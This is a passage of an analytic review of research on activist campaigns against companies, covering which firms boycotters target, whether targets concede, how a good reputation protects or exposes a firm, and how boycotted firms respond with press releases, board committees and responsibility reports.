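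### Being chosen and giving in

A feature that makes a company a likely target doesn't necessarily make it likely to concede. *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets* (Lenox and Eesley, 2009) analyzes targeting and concession separately. Lenox and Eesley built a model of an activist campaign, used it to make predictions based on company features that outsiders can observe, and tested these predictions on environmental campaigns against US companies from 1988 to 2003. The study was one of the first attempts to test the theory of private politics with data.

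The questions need to be kept apart because of the selection problem. If activists targeted any large company for the publicity, but small companies only when they knew the managers were sympathetic, a researcher might wrongly conclude that size makes companies resist.

One remedy is to first estimate how likely each company was to be targeted, then include that estimate when analysing what happened to the targets. King (2011) did this for share prices and news coverage, and his results barely changed. He does not report doing it for concessions, where the problem is probably worse because activists care more about winning than about moving a share price.

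Target size shows how much the answer depends on the question.

**Do activists choose larger companies?** *Through the mud or in the boardroom* (Eesley, DeCelles and Lenox, 2016) summarises earlier research as finding that activists prefer larger, more visible companies that sell to consumers. But when King compared boycotted companies with the 500 largest public companies in the United States, size made no significant difference to whether a company was boycotted. A company was more likely to be boycotted if it had been boycotted before, if boycotters often targeted its industry, or if it placed high in *Fortune*'s ranking. Among the country's largest companies, additional size therefore seems to add little to the chance of a boycott. Size may also have had an indirect effect, since bigger companies tend to rank higher.

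Breitinger and Bonardi (2016), in *Private Politics Daily*, found that size did matter among very large companies when activists only criticised them. They used an international record of criticism of Fortune 500 companies in internet posts and media statements from 2006 to 2009. Activists more often criticised large and visible companies in certain industries, and companies from countries with strong institutions and high living standards. Because criticism takes little effort, activists can direct it at whichever company comes to mind first, but they may choose the target of a boycott more carefully.

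Newspapers cover boycotts of larger companies more. King estimates that a company with twice as many employees received about 22% more follow-up articles, and that its share price fell by about half a percentage point more when the boycott was announced.

King found no significant relationship between a company's size and whether it conceded. Larger companies attract more coverage, and coverage is associated with concessions, but this effect is too small for a study of 177 cases to detect. The average boycott received only 0.6 follow-up articles, so the 22% increase that comes with doubling a company's workforce is about 0.13 of an article. Even if a full article raises the chance of a concession by 7 percentage points, that increase would raise it by less than one point.

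| Question | Evidence | Did larger companies stand out? |
|---|---|---|
| Do activists boycott them more? | King, against the 500 largest US companies | No |
| Do activists criticise them more? | Breitinger and Bonardi, Fortune 500 companies | Yes |
| Do newspapers cover the boycott more? | King, 177 targets | Yes, by about 22% for twice the workforce |
| Do they concede more? | King, 177 targets | No clear difference |

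Activists who target a big company therefore gain publicity for their cause more than a better chance of winning. Small companies are probably no easier to defeat, at least among those large enough to be publicly traded and covered by a national newspaper.

### Combinations of conditions

King's regressions are less helpful if a tactic works only in certain circumstances. The sociologist Marc Dixon and his colleagues therefore used qualitative comparative analysis in *Social Protest and Corporate Change* (2016) to study social movement organisations' campaigns against companies in the 1990s and early 2000s.

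In the simplest form of the method, a researcher records which conditions were present in each campaign, groups campaigns with the same combination, and looks for combinations that nearly always led to success. Here is an invented example with 40 campaigns.

| Far-reaching protest | Highly visible company | Government support | Campaigns | Companies that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | 4 |
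| Yes | Yes | No | 6 | 6 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Yes | No | No | 9 | 1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 7 | 1 |
| No | Yes | No | 9 | 0 |

The campaigns in the first two rows all succeeded and differ only in government support, so far-reaching protest against a visible company does not need government support to succeed. The first and third rows differ only in the company's visibility, so far-reaching protest with government support does not need a visible company. Success therefore requires far-reaching protest combined with either a visible company or government support.

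A simple comparison of averages would miss this. In the example, 16 of the 24 campaigns with far-reaching protest succeeded, against one of the 16 without it. But that two-in-three success rate for protest fell to one in nine when the company was obscure and the government was leaving it alone.

Dixon and colleagues found that far-reaching protest helped activists when the target was highly visible, and when the protest came with supportive action by the state or significant media scrutiny. They also found several routes to success, and several to outcomes more favorable to the company.

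Shell's retreat over Brent Spar fits the pattern because all of these conditions were present. StarKist fits less well because its boycott drew only small protests, which suggests that a film seen by millions can partly substitute for large protests.

The method can find that protest and state support go together in successful campaigns, but it can't divide the credit between them.

The method has other weaknesses. The researcher decides where "visible" begins and how much protest is "far-reaching", and changing a threshold can move a campaign from one row to another. Some combinations also never occur. No campaign in the example combined limited protest with an obscure company, so the researcher has to decide whether to assume anything about such cases. Unlike a regression, the simple version produces no standard errors, so six successes out of six can look like a rule even when they are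 partly luck. The finding that the effect of protest depends on circumstances is therefore more believable than any exact combination of conditions.

### Which tactics activists use

Activists also differ in the tactics available to them. Eesley and colleagues found that, within a single social movement, social movement organisations relied mostly on boycotts and protests, while religious groups and activist investors relied more on lawsuits and proxy votes, in which shareholders vote on a resolution.

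Religious groups did call boycotts in King's sample, however. Many were on the religious right, such as the Christian Action Coalition, and pressed companies on morality. "Religious groups" can therefore mean quite different organisations, and their choice of tactic probably depends on whether they own shares.

Eesley and colleagues found that protests and boycotts were associated with more media attention. Lawsuits and proxy votes received relatively little, but investors saw the targeted companies as riskier, which fits Vasi and King's finding on shareholder activism. Protests and boycotts seem to threaten a company through the public, and lawsuits and proxy votes through the people who finance it. Eesley and colleagues measured attention and perceived risk, not concessions, so their results don't establish which kind of tactic wins concessions more often.

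*Research identifies tactics for successful activist campaigns*, an article from Colorado State University, describes a study that compared successful campaigns with failed ones. Theodore Waldron, Chad Navis, Elizabeth Karam and Gideon Markman examined campaigns by groups such as Greenpeace and PETA against companies including Home Depot and McDonald's. They divide a campaign into three stages.

1. **Initiation.** Activists argue that a practice common across an industry is no longer acceptable. The company replies that the practice is normal. Successful campaigns relied at this stage on claims about ethics and law, on the consequences of doing nothing, and on alternatives to the practice.
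2. **Translation.** Activists hold the particular company responsible, and it disputes this. They accuse it of hypocrisy and rally opposition, but they also describe the commercial benefits of changing and praise companies that have already changed.
3. **Intensification.** Activists increase the pressure, still mostly through attacks on the company. It stops arguing about whether it is to blame and concentrates on resisting change.

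The praise in the second stage is a cheap version of the reward in Baron and Diermeier's model.

In some failed campaigns, activists had kept changing their message, claims or tactics. Some had been too aggressive or too passive, and moderate tactics did best. Companies were harder to move if they had dealt with activists before and adapted their practices, or if they had a loose structure, such as a franchise.

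The advice about consistency may have cause and effect backwards. The practitioners Woods interviewed escalate when a company ignores them, so a failing campaign will try more tactics than one that wins in a month. The researchers' own three stages also involve changing claims during a campaign. It may be useful to distinguish planned escalation behind one demand from a campaign that keeps changing what it is about.

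The label "moderate" has a similar problem. A researcher who already knows the result may call a blockade too aggressive only because it failed. Greenpeace's occupation of Brent Spar was not moderate, but the campaign succeeded. The finding about franchises is easier to believe, because a head office may be unable to order independent owners to change. It probably depends on the demand, though, since McDonald's is largely a franchise business and still agreed to replace its polystyrene boxes.

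Failed campaigns are also hard to study because activists tend to play them down or leave them out of their own accounts. Waldron and his colleagues had to look for them elsewhere. A study based mainly on what campaigners publish would include too many successes and too little evidence about why other campaigns failed.

### Whether the old rates still hold

Most of this evidence comes from before 2006, when a boycott usually needed a newspaper to reach the public. Social media has since made it much easier to call one. In 2017 King told Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research that he had never seen so many boycotts announced in such a short time, and wondered whether their effect was weakening because the public can't follow any one controversy for long. He suggested that some companies might do better to wait a boycott out. According to UT News, the increase was probably overwhelming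 the public.

If they are right, coverage may still predict concessions even as each new boycott becomes less likely to get coverage. The base rate of concessions would then have fallen even though King's explanation was still correct. A sample that ends in 2005 can't show whether this has happened.

Companies also increasingly face activists on both sides of an issue. *Heterogeneous Stakeholder Pressure* (2026) uses shareholder proposals to study how conflicting demands affect whether companies adopt socially responsible policies. It proposes that the effect depends on whether the groups collaborate and how receptive managers and shareholders already are. Conflicting demands raise the concession cost because agreeing with one group provokes the other, as happened when Dayton-Hudson dropped its support for Planned Parenthood.

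In Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand* (2019), King says effective boycotts differ from weak ones mainly in how well organised the protesters are. An angry post can spread quickly, but people are more likely to act on it if they belong to a group or have activist friends. His example is SoulCycle, an exercise-class chain whose mostly liberal customers turned on it in 2019 when the chair of its parent company planned a fundraiser for President Trump. Because customers exercised together, regulars who kept coming had to do so in front of people who now disapproved.

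## Whether a good reputation protects a firm or exposes it

King found in 2008 that news coverage did most to win concessions from companies whose reputations had recently fallen. Researchers agree less about what a good reputation does before anything goes wrong. Many managers hope it works as insurance, so that investors, customers and regulators who know a company for its good deeds will give it the benefit of the doubt when someone accuses it. There is evidence for this view, but also for the view that activists may prefer to attack admired companies, because the attacks get more notice and the companies have more to lose.

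### Which companies activists choose

King and McDonnell (2015), in *Good Firms, Good Targets*, tested the two views using boycotts of US companies between 1990 and 2005. They looked at each company's reputation before the boycott and at its prosocial claims (public statements about its own socially beneficial activity) over the previous six months. Activists boycotted companies with better reputations and more prosocial claims more often, the opposite of what we would expect if a good reputation protected a firm.

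King and McDonnell offer two reasons why a good reputation can expose a firm to activists. A company that presents itself as responsible creates expectations, so conduct that would go unnoticed at another company stands out and does more damage. Activists also want publicity for their cause, and targeting a well-regarded company brings more of it.

Sharon Gilad, who reviewed a draft of the chapter for the online law journal Jotwell in 2013, was not surprised that reputation attracts boycotts, since reputation mostly reflects commercial success and activists were already known to prefer visible targets. The result on claims troubled her more, because it would mean that activists push responsible companies to become more responsible and leave the worst ones alone. She acknowledged that claims may be a poor guide to conduct and that activists may recognize this.

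The timing makes the result on claims hard to interpret. Most of the campaigners Woods interviewed try to talk to a company before attacking it in public. A company that has just heard from activists has a reason to publicise its good works, so a researcher could find extra claims before a boycott even if the claims had not attracted any activists.

King and McDonnell studied how often activists attacked companies, not how much harm the attacks did. King found in 2011 that shares of companies ranked as admired fell less after a boycott announcement, at least at first. Both results can be right, because a company can be boycotted more often but lose less each time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an admired company has a 10% chance of a boycott in any year and loses 0.3% of its value when one comes, while an ordinary company has a 4% chance and loses 0.6%. The admired company's expected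 loss is larger, at 0.03% of its value a year against 0.024%.

### Experiments on hypocrisy

In experiments reported in *Corporate hypocrisy*, Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) showed people a company's statement about its social responsibility and a report of conduct that contradicted it, and varied the order. People judged the company more hypocritical when the statement came first. A company that has publicised its social responsibility may therefore suffer more for the same misconduct than one that does so only afterwards, in its own defence.

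In *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*, Wagner, Korschun and Troebs trace perceptions of corporate hypocrisy to two separate causes, deception and mere inconsistency, and find that these perceptions affect what people think, feel and do. An activist can therefore damage a company by showing that its conduct doesn't match its advertisements, without proving that anyone meant to mislead.

However, a good reputation may soften the reaction. *Effects of inconsistent CSR information on customers' attitudes* (2020), which reports an experiment on contradictory information about a company's social responsibility (CSR), concludes that the company's reputation and people's belief in its responsibility can act as a buffer.

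Participants in experiments like these usually learn about a company in a few minutes and then answer questions. Their answers may be a poor guide to what they would buy. Most social media posts about the Goya boycott supported it, but the company's sales rose.

### Good deeds as insurance

In 2005 the management scholar Paul Godfrey proposed that philanthropy builds "moral capital", goodwill that a company can draw on when it gets into trouble. *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value* (Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen, 2008) tested this with an event study of 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003. Good works aimed at society at large, or at groups with no trading relationship with the company, gave its share price some protection, but those aimed at trading partners gave none, perhaps because investors regard them as ordinary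 business.

Other researchers have found similar protection after different kinds of trouble. Rigoglioso (2005), in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, reports that Schnietz and Epstein studied the 1999 trade talks in Seattle and found that large companies with a reputation for social responsibility lost less value than others. Akey, Lewellen and Liskovich, in *Hacking Global Reputations*, found that social responsibility offsets part of the harm when a hack damages a company's reputation. Of these events, only Seattle involved a protest, and that comparison again rests on a few days of trading.

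Minor and Morgan (2011), in *CSR as Reputation Insurance*, explain the protection differently. When a company recalls a product, investors and regulators use its past conduct to help judge whether it was unlucky or badly managed. Minor and Morgan collected 184 recalls by S&P 500 companies between 1991 and 2006, and measured the abnormal stock return over the day of each announcement and the day before. KLD, a ratings firm, had scored the companies separately for good works, such as donations, and for harm, such as disputes with safety regulators.

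| Company's record | Recalls | Average abnormal return | Spread between recalls (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good works only | 19 | +1.10% | 2.97 |
| Neither good works nor harm | 55 | −0.50% | 4.63 |
| Harm only | 83 | −0.90% | 5.86 |
| Both good works and harm | 27 | −2.51% | 8.97 |

Minor and Morgan conclude that good works protect a company only if it also avoids harm. They think a company that does both good and harm fares worst because investors see its good works as a cover for bad behaviour. For a company worth $20bn, a 2.51% fall in value is about $500m.

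The spreads are so wide that none of the four averages differs significantly from zero. Of the six comparisons between groups, only the one between good works alone and harm alone is significant at the 5% level, and only narrowly. The finding that doing both is worse than doing neither could easily be due to chance.

Minor and Morgan's main illustration is Boston Scientific, a maker of stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. Its score for good works stayed the same for years while its score for harm got worse. Its shares rose 5.5% after a recall in 1998, but fell 5.7% after one in 1999 and 18.9% after one in 2004. Minor and Morgan attribute the change to its worsening record. But they use KLD's score for conduct in the same year as each recall, so a recall could have lowered the score that they use to explain the market's reaction to it. Regulators had also put the company under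 criminal investigation in 2002, which was a much greater concern for investors than its rating.

*The Value of Corporate Citizenship* (Minor, 2015) extends the data to 2012 and separates a company's record on its products from its record in the community. Companies with a high product rating lost 2.5 to 3.2 percentage points less of their value after a recall than companies with a low one, a difference of about $1bn for the average company with a recall. They also had fewer recalls. Companies with a high community rating got no such protection and had more recalls. Minor suggests that managers who expect goodwill to limit the damage from a recall take less care to prevent one.

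This is nearly the opposite of what Godfrey and colleagues found. Minor criticises their 178 cases as "opportunistically drawn", while he used every recall indexed by the Wall Street Journal. The kind of trouble may matter too. A lawsuit can be about anything, so investors may rely on their general impression of the company. A recall raises a narrower question about how the company makes and sells its products.

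Minor also proposes that some companies donate insincerely and that investors punish them when trouble exposes their insincerity. He added this explanation after his results contradicted his original model, so it needs testing on new data.

The data also don't clearly support his explanation of why a product record protects companies. If investors were judging how careful a company had been, its safety record should matter most, but when he examined the separate parts of the rating, safety made no significant difference. Disputes over market practices, such as predatory pricing, came closest to making one. With only about 200 recalls, he could have missed a real effect of safety.

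The protection a good reputation gives a firm may not last. According to the business school HEC Paris, citing a 2017 study by Shiu and Yang, it quickly disappears after a further negative event. A campaign usually produces a series of bad stories, so protection against the first might not help much.

A good reputation should also protect a company less in an activist campaign than in a recall. A recall may result from bad luck, and a record of care can persuade people that it did. But activists usually attack something a company chose to do, and a record of care can't persuade people that a policy was an accident. Nobody thought, for example, that StarKist's purchases of tuna caught with dolphins were accidental.

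### Which companies say they fear a backlash

Sumner (2022), in *Why Do Companies Care About Public Opinion?*, studied whether companies expect their political activity to provoke boycotts. She used the annual reports that listed US companies file with the stock-market regulator, and interviews with people who had seen corporate decisions at first hand. Larger companies were more likely to mention the kinds of trouble a backlash can cause, as were the few companies with female chief executives. Companies worried more about their brand and reputation than about their revenue, which fits King's view of what moves managers.

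Listing a risk in an annual report doesn't prove that a company fears it, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, and large companies have more lawyers to identify risks. Sumner's interviews are better evidence, because the people interviewed were quite concerned about boycotts and understood that seeking political influence could provoke one.

*The Cost of Doing Politics*, Sumner's book containing this research, argues that fear of a backlash makes companies hide their political efforts or present them more attractively. They don't give up those efforts, because the policies that threaten them remain. When Minneapolis proposed a $15 minimum wage, a restaurant owner whom Sumner calls Mary may have been the only company representative to oppose it openly. She received abusive emails, though no one organised a boycott. Other businesses worked through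 trade groups and the Chamber of Commerce. When neighbouring St. Paul considered a similar law, its opponents couldn't find a business owner willing to talk to reporters.

### Four things that the studies measure

The studies seem to disagree partly because they use "reputation" or "responsibility" to mean different things. One meaning is how outsiders rank a company at a given time. A high ranking seems to bring more boycotts but smaller initial losses from each one.

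A company can still rank high after a recent fall in reputation, and King's 2008 result concerns the fall rather than the level. Well-regarded companies seem to fear such a fall. In Georgetown University's *Boycotts Convince Highly Reputable Companies to Increase Giving*, McDonnell says that they are "really worried" about losing a valuable asset, and so react defensively to a boycott.

King and McDonnell counted companies' past claims about themselves and found that those that had made more claims faced more boycotts. Minor and Morgan used KLD's ratings, which record what outsiders think a company has done, and found some protection, at least for companies that avoided harm. The two findings don't contradict each other, because a company can announce a great deal and do little, or the reverse.

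The effect of a good reputation probably depends most on whether the campaign attacks the quality that the company advertises. Minor found that a company's record protected it only when the record was related to the accident, and the hypocrisy experiments found harm when conduct contradicted a claim. A reputation that closely matches the accusation can therefore help or hurt the company more, depending largely on whether the accusation is true. A clothing company that advertises its ethics can invite reporters to visit its factories if they are well run, but if they are bad, its advertisements become evidence against it.

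None of these studies measured all four for the same companies, so this explanation is untested. The StarKist boycott shows how the scores can change during a single campaign. The scores below are rough judgements from its history.

| | April 1988, when the boycott began | April 1990, after the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Level of reputation | Probably high, since it was the world's largest tuna canner and a household name | Probably still high, since its profits had reportedly risen |
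| Recent fall | Yes, after the film of dying dolphins aired in March | Partly repaired |
| Past claims about dolphins | Apparently few | A public promise, and soon a label on every can |
| Campaign attacks an advertised quality | No, because StarKist wasn't selling kindness to dolphins | Yes, if dolphins were still dying for its tuna |

In 1988 activists couldn't accuse StarKist of breaking a promise, so they relied on the film to make people care. The company's efforts to reduce dolphin deaths were apparently too little known to earn it much goodwill.

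The pledge gave StarKist a record on the issue activists had campaigned about, and Minor's results suggest this record should help the company if something went wrong. It also gave activists a specific claim to check. From then on, the label's value depended on fishing crews at sea, whom neither shoppers nor StarKist's managers could easily watch.

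## How targeted firms change their claims, committees and reports

StarKist's dolphin-safe label was part of a concession, but roughly three in four boycotted companies concede nothing. Many of those still publicise their good works more, and some set up a board committee on social issues or start publishing an annual report about them. Such changes usually cost much less than meeting the demand, and critics often dismiss them as greenwashing, but McDonnell, King and Soule argue that they can make a company easier to persuade later.

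### Changing the subject

McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, studied what companies publish about themselves once a boycott begins. Their sample came from boycotts of US companies reported in six national newspapers between 1990 and 2005. Because some boycotts had several targets, they counted each pair of boycott and company separately, which left 221 pairs after they dropped companies with missing data.

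The study measured prosocial claims by searching two press-release services for announcements that linked a company to a socially beneficial activity, such as disaster relief, environmental programmes, education or the arts. It counted each company's announcements in the six months before and the six months after the boycott call. It excluded awards and announcements sent out by other organisations, because the company did not control their timing.

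To allow for general trends, McDonnell and King compared each boycotted company with a matched one. They drew three candidates at random from the 500 largest listed companies, all from the same part of *Fortune*'s ranking, and kept the one whose number of earlier claims was closest to the boycotted company's.

| | Claims in the six months before | Claims in the six months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
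| Boycotted companies | 2.42 | 3.37 | +0.95 |
| Matched companies | 2.61 | 2.41 | −0.20 |

(The figure of 2.41 follows from the average that they report for both groups together.)

The average boycotted company put out about one more announcement in six months than it otherwise would have. The increase is about 58% in a regression that allows for each company's other press releases. Most of the difference comes from the boycotted companies publishing more, so the result doesn't depend much on the choice of matched companies. As with the refunds of political contributions, though, part of the increase may be a response to the scandal behind the boycott.

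None of the announcements after a boycott call mentioned the boycott, and McDonnell and King think this is deliberate. Suppose a clothing company is accused of using sweatshops. If it announces a gift to flood victims, people who have been reading about sweatshops will also read something good about the company. This dilutes the bad publicity without refuting the accusation or committing the company to anything the activists want. A denial would repeat the accusation and imply that it deserves an answer, while a promise of better conditions would cost money and admit that the activists had a point.

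This is a sensible response if the boycott mainly threatens the company's image. The executive director of Earth Island Institute, quoted by McDonnell and King, hoped to make Heinz known as the world's largest killer of dolphins when the company wanted to look health-conscious and caring. A press release is also quick to write and goes to the same newspapers that are reporting the boycott.

Balsiger distinguishes symbolic responses, which consist only of communication, from substantive ones, which involve action. Extra press releases could reflect either. McDonnell and King found that announcements after a boycott were no longer than earlier ones and no more likely to involve a donation or a partner organisation, and that the donations were no larger. If each announcement represented as much giving as before, more announcements could mean more giving in total, but the companies might equally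 have been announcing gifts they would previously have made without comment.

The study doesn't test whether the extra claims helped the companies, and McDonnell and Werner's results on refunds are too imprecise to settle the question.

### Habit and confidence

McDonnell and King then asked which boycotted companies made the most claims. Some boycotts threaten companies much less than others. In 1996, for example, the American String Teachers Association called for a boycott of Burger King over a commercial that made cello players look nerdy, and probably few newspaper readers heard about it.

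Companies made more claims when newspapers ran more articles about the boycott. The paper's text reports a 12% increase for each extra article, while the coefficient in its table implies 14%. The mismatch is larger for reputation. According to the text, companies in the top third of *Fortune*'s ranking made 30% more claims than those in the middle third, but the coefficient implies only 9%. The table marks that result as significant at the 5% level, although its test statistic of 1.6 is too low even for a one-tailed test.

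Companies that had made more claims before the boycott also made more afterwards. This is weak evidence that the boycott affected their claims, because the analysis counts claims made after the boycott, not the increase. A company that issued six announcements before the boycott and six after would fit this finding even if the boycott had changed nothing.

McDonnell and King's more original findings concern combinations of these factors. In the first, which they call threat amplification, a company relies on a response it has practised and uses it more as the threat grows. Its staff already know how to write such announcements, and the public expects them. A company that has presented itself as virtuous also risks looking hypocritical if it goes quiet when challenged. McDonnell and King estimate that each extra article about the boycott raised the number of claims by about 9% at a company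 that had made none before, and by about 18% at a company that had made three.

They also report that, among companies with three earlier claims, heavy coverage more than doubled the chance of a large response. This compares coverage one standard deviation above the average with coverage one standard deviation below it. The average was 1.82 articles and the standard deviation was 2.10, so the low value is -0.28 articles, which is impossible. The true difference between little coverage and a lot must be smaller than reported.

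The second combination, which McDonnell and King call buffering, has the opposite effect. They expected well-regarded companies to respond more because these companies generally have more to lose. But a well-regarded company that has already made many claims may feel safe and respond less. McDonnell and King illustrate this with the estimated chance that a company would make at least four claims in the six months after a boycott.

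| Claims in the six months before | Company not in *Fortune*'s ranking | Company in the top third |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 1% | 8% |
| Six | About 30% | About 30% |
| Ten | Nearly 70% | A little over 50% |

Among companies that had made few earlier claims, highly ranked ones respond more than others. This difference disappears at about six earlier claims, and above that number highly ranked companies respond less.

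The percentages themselves can't be right. They imply that about 70% of companies with six earlier claims cut their output by half or more after a boycott, even though boycotted companies increased theirs on average. They probably describe a company with an unusual combination of other features. The reversal at the bottom of the table also depends on companies with very many claims, and there can't have been many, since the average was 2.42.

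The data also don't show what managers felt. McDonnell and King offer a second explanation, that another announcement adds little when a company has already made a dozen. A complacent company and one that sensibly saw no use in making another would look the same in the data.

### Board committees and annual reports

A company can respond to a single boycott with press releases and stop when it ends, but companies that face activists year after year may want a more permanent response. In *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, McDonnell, King and Soule (2015) studied two responsibility structures, a board committee whose duties include social or environmental issues and a regular public report on the company's social responsibility.

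Their main example is Nike. For decades activists accused it of using sweatshops, and it first answered that it did not own the factories. In the late 1990s students protested at more than 40 universities that had contracts with the company. Nike adopted a code of conduct for its suppliers in 1999 and carried out more than 600 factory audits over the next five years. In 2001 it set up a board committee with four independent directors and published its first responsibility report. It has since agreed to nearly all of its shareholders' proposals on social issues.

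To see whether this was typical, McDonnell and colleagues tracked 300 companies from 1993 to 2009, chosen at random from those that had been in the Fortune 500 at some point in that period. Kellogg Insight reports that the share with a committee rose from about 13% to 28%, and the share with a report from almost none to about 26%.

The researchers counted the boycotts and the shareholder proposals on social issues that each company faced per year. Almost 90% of these challenges were shareholder proposals. The average company faced a boycott about once every 16 years and a proposal about once every two years.

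Companies that had faced more challenges in one year were more likely to set up a committee or start a report in the next. Each extra challenge raised the odds of a committee by about 26% and the odds of a first report by about 16%, though the result for reports is statistically significant only in a one-tailed test. In a typical year, only about 1.1% of companies without a committee created one. In a separate analysis of boycotts, a boycott raised that figure to about 1.8%. Most companies that set up committees can't have done so because of a boycott the year before.

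Reports were also becoming fashionable. A firm's odds of issuing its first report rose by more than a quarter each year, more than they rose with each additional challenge.

In one analysis, boycotts predicted only committees and shareholder proposals predicted only reports. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that a boycott threatens a company's reputation, so the company wants directors who can deal with critics before they go public, while a proposal makes investors see the company as risky, so the company gives them more information. This is plausible, but in a second analysis that estimated both choices together, proposals predicted committees too. A rough calculation from the margins of error also suggests that boycotts and proposals did not differ significantly in their effect on committees or reports.

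Most companies that created a committee or started publishing responsibility reports weren't conceding to a specific proposal. The researchers found no proposal that requested a committee. They found 194 that requested a responsibility report or more detail in one, but only three companies published a first report in the year after such a request. A company could still have given in to the same request a few years later.

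### How the researchers measured receptivity

Receptivity is how readily a company engages with later activist requests. Shareholder proposals are a good measure of it because a company's response is public and takes one of three forms. At the time, anyone who had held $2,000 of a company's shares for a year could submit a proposal to the annual meeting. The company could agree to the request, and the shareholder would then withdraw the proposal. It could let shareholders vote, which was usually harmless to management because the votes did not bind the board and only four of 1,181 proposals to the largest companies won a majority between 2006 and 2014. Or it could ask the US stock-market regulator for permission to leave the proposal out.

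Until 2009 the regulator let companies exclude shareholder proposals that asked for an assessment of environmental risk. General Electric still put one on the ballot in 1998. The paper company Mead excluded one in 2001, and Gillette agreed to the request in one it received in 2003.

McDonnell and colleagues combined a company's responses in each year into a score from −1 to 1. If P is the number of proposals it agreed to, N the number it tried to exclude and V the number it received, then

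receptivity = (P² − PN) ÷ V² when P is larger than N,

receptivity = (PN − N²) ÷ V² when N is larger than P,

and the score is zero when P and N are equal.

| Agreed to | Let go to a vote | Tried to exclude | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | −0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A company that agreed to the only proposal it received gets a perfect score, while a company that agreed to three out of five gets 0.24. In years without a proposal, the researchers carried over the company's last score. Because most company-years had no proposal, the score often reflects a single decision made years earlier. That makes the measure noisy, but random noise should hide an effect more often than create one, and the main result held when the researchers coded the years without proposals differently.

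### Whether the structures made companies more receptive

The researchers again matched companies, using their first analysis to estimate each company's chance of creating a committee or starting a report in a given year. They paired each company that did so with the company that did not but had the closest estimated chance. This gave 77 pairs for reports and 44 for committees. They compared how the two companies' receptivity changed from the year before the committee or report began to the year after.

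Receptivity rose by 0.23 more at the companies that adopted a structure. If every company received exactly one proposal a year, this would equal 23 in 100 companies moving up one step, from trying to exclude the proposal to allowing a vote, or from allowing a vote to agreeing. The gap was between 0.15 and 0.23 two, three and four years after adoption, though only 73 of the 121 pairs remained by the fourth year.

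But most of the gap comes from a decline at the matched companies, where receptivity fell by about 0.15. At the adopters it rose by only about 0.08. McDonnell and colleagues mention evidence that companies in general were excluding more proposals, perhaps because earlier openness had attracted more of them. So a committee or a report seems to have done more to prevent a decline in receptivity than to increase it. That still helps activists, but less than the Nike story suggests.

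The main rival explanation is that companies create committees when they are already inclined to listen. A new chief executive who wants better relations with critics might set up a committee and also start agreeing to proposals. In that case, the committee would not have caused the change.

McDonnell and colleagues tested in two ways whether a broader change in the company, rather than the new structure, explained its greater receptivity. First, they found that a company's earlier receptivity did not predict whether it would adopt a structure. This is weak evidence against a broader change, because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect, and the test would miss a new chief executive who changed everything in the same year. Second, they repeated the matched comparison using KLD's ratings of social responsibility in place of receptivity. If the adopters had been becoming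 more responsible in general, their ratings should have improved more than those of their matches, but they did not improve more. However, the ratings were missing for 27% of the company-years, so the researchers estimated them, and a change of attitude among a company's leaders may take years to affect its rating.

King and his colleagues argue that the committees and reports themselves cause the change. A report gives outsiders facts to use against the company, and a committee has directors who will be blamed if something goes wrong. King adds in Kellogg Insight that the company also gains internal champions for the activists' cause. A responsibility report can run to 200 or 300 pages of detailed measurements, so companies have to hire people who know the subject, often former activists. This explanation is plausible, but the study contains no interviews or internal company records that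 would show it happening.

### Absorbing the critics

Hiring former activists could also be a way to neutralise them. In 1949 the sociologist Philip Selznick described how the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal agency, dealt with powerful local farming interests by giving them a part in its work. He called this co-optation, which means bringing potential opponents into an organisation so that they no longer threaten it. The farming interests stopped being a threat to the agency, but they also gained influence over its policies.

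McDonnell and colleagues compare their findings to Selznick's, except that here the activists gradually co-opt the company. They accept that the company may also influence the activists, who may become less radical and soften their demands as they work closely with a committee. The study's receptivity score can't distinguish the two effects, because it rises both when a company becomes more willing to agree and when activists ask for less.

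Balsiger describes mining companies that fund moderate groups in local conflicts and pay for schools and hospitals, hoping to marginalise more radical opponents. He also describes how large banks, under pressure over the projects they financed, wrote their own standards, the Equator Principles. The principles adopted some of the activists' demands, but covered only one type of lending and lacked the means activists wanted for holding the banks to account.

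A related objection is that companies adopt policies and don't carry them out, which sociologists call decoupling. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a review by Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012), argues that this is only one kind of decoupling. As outside demands for accountability grow, more organisations do carry out their policies, but doing so may do little for the policy's goal. Nike's 600 audits put its code of conduct into practice, for example, but an audit doesn't by itself raise anyone's wages.

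McDonnell and colleagues use the KLD result to argue that adopters weren't simply becoming better companies, which supports their explanation of why receptivity rose. But if responsibility ratings did not improve after companies set up committees and reports, that is also what we would expect if these structures were window dressing. If the result helps show that the structures changed how companies treat activists, it also suggests that they changed little else, at least in the first year.

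### What would separate the two views

Researchers can first compare conduct that outsiders can measure, such as toxic releases, accidents or wages, before and after a company adopts a structure such as a board committee. Naaraayanan and colleagues made a similar comparison for companies under pressure from environmental investors. Studies of board committees have reached conflicting results. In some samples, environmental and social outcomes improved after companies formed committees, while in others, companies with committees had a higher market value but no clear improvement in carbon emissions.

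A second approach is to compare what companies disclose with what they do. *Sustainability committee and environmental decoupling* does this for 11,801 company-years in 37 countries between 2002 and 2019, treating a company as decoupled when its environmental disclosure exceeds its environmental performance. The gap should narrow if a sustainability committee makes the company more transparent, and widen if the committee exists for show. The comparison works only if the performance figures don't come from the people who write the disclosures.

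Researchers could also look more closely at the proposals that companies agreed to.

| Evidence | If the structures give activists influence | If the structures absorb activists |
|---|---|---|
| What the company agreed to | Changes in conduct, such as lower emissions | Mostly meetings and further disclosure |
| Whether it kept the promise | Usually | Seldom, or only on paper |
| Later demands from groups that deal with the committee | As ambitious as before, or more so | Smaller |
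| Treatment of critics who stay outside | Better | No better, or worse |

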